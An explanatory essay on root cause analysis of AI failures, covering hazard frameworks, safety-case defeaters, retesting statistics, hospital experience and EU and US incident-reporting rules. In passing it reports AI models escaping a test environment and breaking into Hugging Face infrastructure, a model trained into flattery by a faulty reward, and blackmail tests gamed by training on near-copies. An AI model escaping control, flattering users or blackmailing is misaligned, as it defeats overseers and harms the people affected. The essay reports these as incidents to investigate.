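*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich in which the search for causes starts before anything has failed. The framework lists 24 "AI hazards", defined as root causes of AI risks, including incorrect labels, unsuitable data splitting and data drift. At each stage of development, a team selects the hazards that could arise, sets a measure and an acceptable limit for each, and treats those that exceed the limit. Some hazards, such as poor design choices, have no numerical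 measure, so the developer justifies the decision in writing and a second person reviews it.

They applied the framework to a neural network that looks for a kind of electrical fault in power grids that can start wildfires. The network warns a person, who decides what to do. They dismissed discriminatory bias as a concern because the data contained only voltage and current, but kept lack of robustness because measurements are noisy. To check robustness, they proposed testing the network on artificially disturbed data. If performance dropped too far, engineers would retrain the network on such data and check that its accuracy on undisturbed data had not suffered. For data drift, they planned to regularly compare new measurements with the training data.

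Schnitzer and colleagues conclude from the case that the framework is effective, but they offer little evidence. They simulated the process in a four-hour interview with the lead data scientist, who was also the domain expert, and they report no failure rates before or after. Some entries on their list are also poor places to end an investigation. "Lack of robustness", for example, is a weakness, and an engineer who finds it after a failure still has to find its cause.

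*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York, ties each stage of development to part of a safety case. It provides standard patterns of argument and a process for producing the evidence to fill them. The six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence.

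In this structure, the root cause determines how much work the team has to redo. If the detector failed because of wrong labels, the team has to redo the data stage and everything after it. If the safety requirements never mentioned children at dusk, the team has to go back a stage further and renew most of the evidence. However, *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that the York method covers only offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before anyone uses it. The method therefore has no stage for faults in a reward signal, like those that OpenAI suspected in its flattering model.

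REAL, the 2026 framework of Bennaceur and colleagues, goes furthest in using failures to question the safety argument itself. Its formula D, S ⊨ R has three terms (assumptions, machine and requirements), and after a failure the team can repair any of them:

- *Change the machine.* Engineers retrain the detector or alter when the car brakes.
- *Change the requirement.* The team replaces "always brake fully for a pedestrian" with gentle braking when the detector is unsure.
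- *Change the assumptions.* The company states how much visibility the car needs.

Before choosing a repair, the team checks that the failure happened in conditions the system was meant to handle. In the simulated braking tests, Bennaceur and colleagues excluded extreme fog as unrealistic but counted failures in 50% fog, because a car could plausibly encounter it. This check matters because changing the assumptions is usually the easiest repair to make and the easiest to abuse. A company can dismiss almost any failure by declaring the conditions out of scope. A new limit on operating conditions protects pedestrians only if something enforces it, such as software that prevents the car from driving in thick fog.

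### How a cause can defeat a claim

Many teams respond to a failure by adding it to their tests. That may leave the safety case just as weak as before. Suppose the detector's safety case contains this argument:

- *Claim.* The detector finds pedestrians reliably in all permitted conditions.
- *Evidence.* It found 98% of the pedestrians in 20,000 test images.
- *Assumption.* The test images represent the roads on which the car will drive.

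A single missed child does not refute the claim, because the evidence already allows for some misses. The team could add 200 images of children at dusk to the tests, retrain the detector and pass. But if the root cause is that survey cars collected all the training and test images during working hours, the assumption is false, and the 98% is almost no evidence of how well the detector works in the evening. The detector may also miss cyclists, wheelchair users and roadworkers after sunset, and no one has tested whether it does.

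Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. The missed child is a weak defeater of the claim itself. The finding about the survey cars breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. This is more serious because it affects every other claim that relies on the same images. A team that records which data each claim depends on can find those claims quickly. Without this record, the team is likely to correct only the claim that led to the investigation.

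The causes of failures can also invalidate numerical claims. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) derives a permitted failure rate for the learned component from a safety target for the whole system, partly with fault trees. It then estimates the probability that the component misclassifies an input drawn at random from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

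An operational profile can become wrong even if the model stays the same. Suppose children at dusk make up 0.1% of the detector's encounters in summer and 0.4% after the clocks go back. If the detector misses 60% of them, these misses add 0.06 percentage points to its overall failure rate in summer and 0.24 in autumn. A safety case that allows a total failure rate of 0.1% would therefore no longer hold after the clock change.

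The assumption that misses are independent is equally vulnerable. If an investigation traces repeated misses to a lasting feature, such as the child's size, any claim that relied on multiplying the probabilities of separate misses no longer holds. Retesting only the scene that failed would not reveal the error in the calculation.

### Testing beyond the original failure

The first check after a correction is to replay the recording that failed. Passing it shows very little, because a retrained model may have learned that particular scene. Testers therefore need new scenes, kept out of training, that share the suspected cause but have different children, streets and weather. Anthropic's blackmail tests showed that training on near copies of a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

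Testers also have to recheck what already worked. Changing one line of ordinary code usually doesn't affect most of a program, but retraining can change a model's response to any input. Suppose the old detector makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 test images, and the new one corrects 300 of them but makes 200 new ones. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, yet the new mistakes could include failures that the team fixed a year ago, because the model stores what it learned earlier and what it learns in retraining in the same parameters. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a model loses much of what it had learned.

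The usual protection against corrected failures returning is a regression suite, a collection of tests for every failure the team has corrected, all of which are run on each new version. The team should keep some examples of each failure out of the training data, or the suite will gradually come to test only whether the model has memorized them.

A correction can also introduce a different kind of fault. When Bennaceur and colleagues replaced their detector with a larger version of the same model, its accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the processing time per image also rose, from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. The car still braked too late for pedestrians at short distance, and the researchers attribute this to the extra processing time. However, a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else probably contributed, which is why a failed correction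 should get its own root cause analysis.

Finding faults and estimating how common they are require different tests, which Dong and colleagues call debug testing and assessment testing. A tester looking for faults chooses difficult scenes, so the share that fail is far higher than on the road. To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester has to choose scenes in the proportions in which they occur, or correct for the difference afterwards.

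### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a car fails to brake once in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. Engineers correct the fault and want to show that the new rate is lower. If the rate were still p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

With p = 0.001, the team needs 2,995 trials without a failure. If it runs 1,000 trials without a failure, it has learned little, because the uncorrected car would pass that test 37% of the time.

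Even 2,995 trials may be too few to recognise a real but modest improvement. If the correction has halved the failure rate, to one in 2,000, the car still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in the test. To have about an 80% chance of confirming such an improvement, the team needs far more trials:

| What the team wants to show | Trials |
|---|---|
| The rate is below 1 in 1,000, with no failures in the test | 2,995 |
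| The same, with one failure allowed | About 4,740 |
| The rate has halved, when the old rate is known exactly | About 19,500, with at most 12 failures |
| The rate has halved, when the old rate has to be measured too | About 37,000 for each version |

Root cause analysis can greatly reduce these numbers. Suppose all the failures involve children at dusk, who make up one in 600 encounters, and the old version misses 60% of them. That gives the original rate of one in 1,000. If the new version misses fewer than 6% of them, the overall rate falls below one in 10,000. Testing the new version only on children at dusk, we can show this with 49 trials without a failure, since 0.94⁴⁹ is just under 5%. We would need almost 30,000 trials if we chose encounters at random.

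The 49 trials are enough only if the diagnosis is right. If half the failures came from a faulty radar, the car would keep failing at half the old rate, and the dusk tests would not reveal it. The team also needs a good estimate of how common such encounters are, and confidence that retraining has not caused failures elsewhere. A sensible plan combines a targeted test of the suspected cause with a broader test that could prove the diagnosis wrong.

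The same arithmetic applies to the remedies of Bennaceur and colleagues. After the change to the braking rule, the car hit children in 2 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 26%. This is a convincing improvement on 100%, but it would not support a claim that the car is safe. For fog, the original experiment used five runs for each type of pedestrian. Five successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Running more simulations that are nearly identical would not help much, because the formula assumes independent trials.

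### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals have used root cause analysis for decades, and their experience shows how the loop can fail at the correction step. In 2017 Kellogg and colleagues reported in *BMJ Quality & Safety* on 302 analyses done over eight years at an American academic hospital. Of these, 106 included proposed solutions. The most common solutions were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reinforcement of existing policy (15.2%). Several kinds of event recurred despite repeated analyses.

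Hibbert and colleagues found much the same in 227 analyses from the Australian state of Victoria (*International Journal for Quality in Health Care*, 2018). They rated 8% of the recommendations as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. Of the analyses, 72% had no strong recommendation.

Such ratings follow a hierarchy that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed. Weak actions, such as training and warnings, depend on people remembering to behave differently. Medium ones, such as checklists, make the right behaviour easier. Strong ones, such as a connector that does not fit the wrong tube, make the error difficult or impossible. For the detector, telling test drivers to be more careful at dusk would be weak, an alarm for inattentive drivers would be medium, and software that prevents the car from driving after sunset would be strong.

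Recurrence alone does not prove that the weak actions failed. Neither study could show how many events would have occurred without them, and most of these events are too rare for one hospital to detect a moderate improvement. The hierarchy also rests more on engineering judgement than on controlled trials. Still, the pattern is plausible, because training is quick, costs little and is within the investigating team's power, whereas redesigning equipment may need money and permission from people outside the team. AI companies face the same temptation to choose the easier fix, because they can add a line to a system prompt in an afternoon.

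### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on incidents, and most of them apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these systems include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assesses people for credit. The Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle rules and exempts fraud detection from the high-risk category for credit, so its incident rules would mostly not apply to the two systems in the running examples.

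The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Establishing that link means finding that the system contributed to the harm, which is much easier than finding out why the system failed. Providers may send an incomplete report first. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

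The article also prohibits the provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. An engineer who retrained the only copy of a failed model to test a diagnosis could break this rule.

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to investigate the causes immediately. If the system does not comply with the Act, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

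Most providers do not have to do this yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Article 20* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for the duty to take corrective action. The Act began to apply generally in August 2026 as planned, but Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will matter mainly once the postponed rules apply.

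Authorities will be able to examine causes themselves. Under the amended AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they can obtain a provider's training and test data, and its source code if other evidence proves insufficient. If they find that a system breaks the rules, they can order a correction within 15 working days or less. If the provider does not comply and the authorities restrict the system, they must indicate whether the problem lies in the system or in shortcomings of the technical standards it followed. They can also order changes to a system that complies fully but is still dangerous. Like REAL, the law therefore allows that the requirement may have been wrong.

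Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to notify the Commission's AI Office of serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm. The Act does not require a root cause analysis in these notifications, but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed calls for one.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, and argues that it was reportable but that future ones may not be. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on recent incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises press reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there were,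 where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices. The answers would describe the corrections, but the Commission also needs to know the causes to judge whether those corrections were suitable.

### Standards, medical devices and US state laws

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations, is voluntary, although a customer can require it by contract. Clause 10.2 applies when an organisation finds a nonconformity, which is an unmet requirement. The organisation must deal with the consequences, determine the causes, and check whether similar problems exist or could occur elsewhere. For example, after finding a problem with children at dusk, the detector's team would check for a similar one with cyclists at dusk. After any corrective action, the organisation must review whether it worked. But the standard governs how the organisation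 manages AI, so a single wrong output is not necessarily a nonconformity.

Medical device rules are stricter. In the United States, a manufacturer must investigate each reportable event and evaluate its cause. Since February 2026, American quality rules have also incorporated the standard ISO 13485, which requires device makers to determine the causes of nonconformities, review whether corrections were effective and verify that the corrections have not made the device less safe. The last check matters most for a retrained model. EU device law also requires manufacturers to investigate serious incidents. To avoid double reporting, the AI Act will require reports on AI medical devices only for breaches of fundamental rights.

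American state laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, focus on fast notification. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Each report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and briefly describe what happened. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline and is due to take effect in January 2027.

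| Rule | Time limit for reporting or action | Must someone look for the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | An investigation is compulsory, but the text does not expressly require a root cause |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Immediately | Yes, if the system presents a risk |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | Only under the voluntary code |
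| ISO/IEC 42001 | No fixed limit | Yes, for a nonconformity |
| US medical device rules | Usually 30 days, 5 working days in urgent cases | Yes |
| California | 15 days, 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | No |

A short deadline suits a first warning but leaves too little time for most diagnoses. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find one bug in Claude Code, and OpenAI took months to explain why its models kept mentioning goblins. A regulator that wants a reliable diagnosis therefore has to require a second report, and a third once the company has run enough trials to show that the correction worked.
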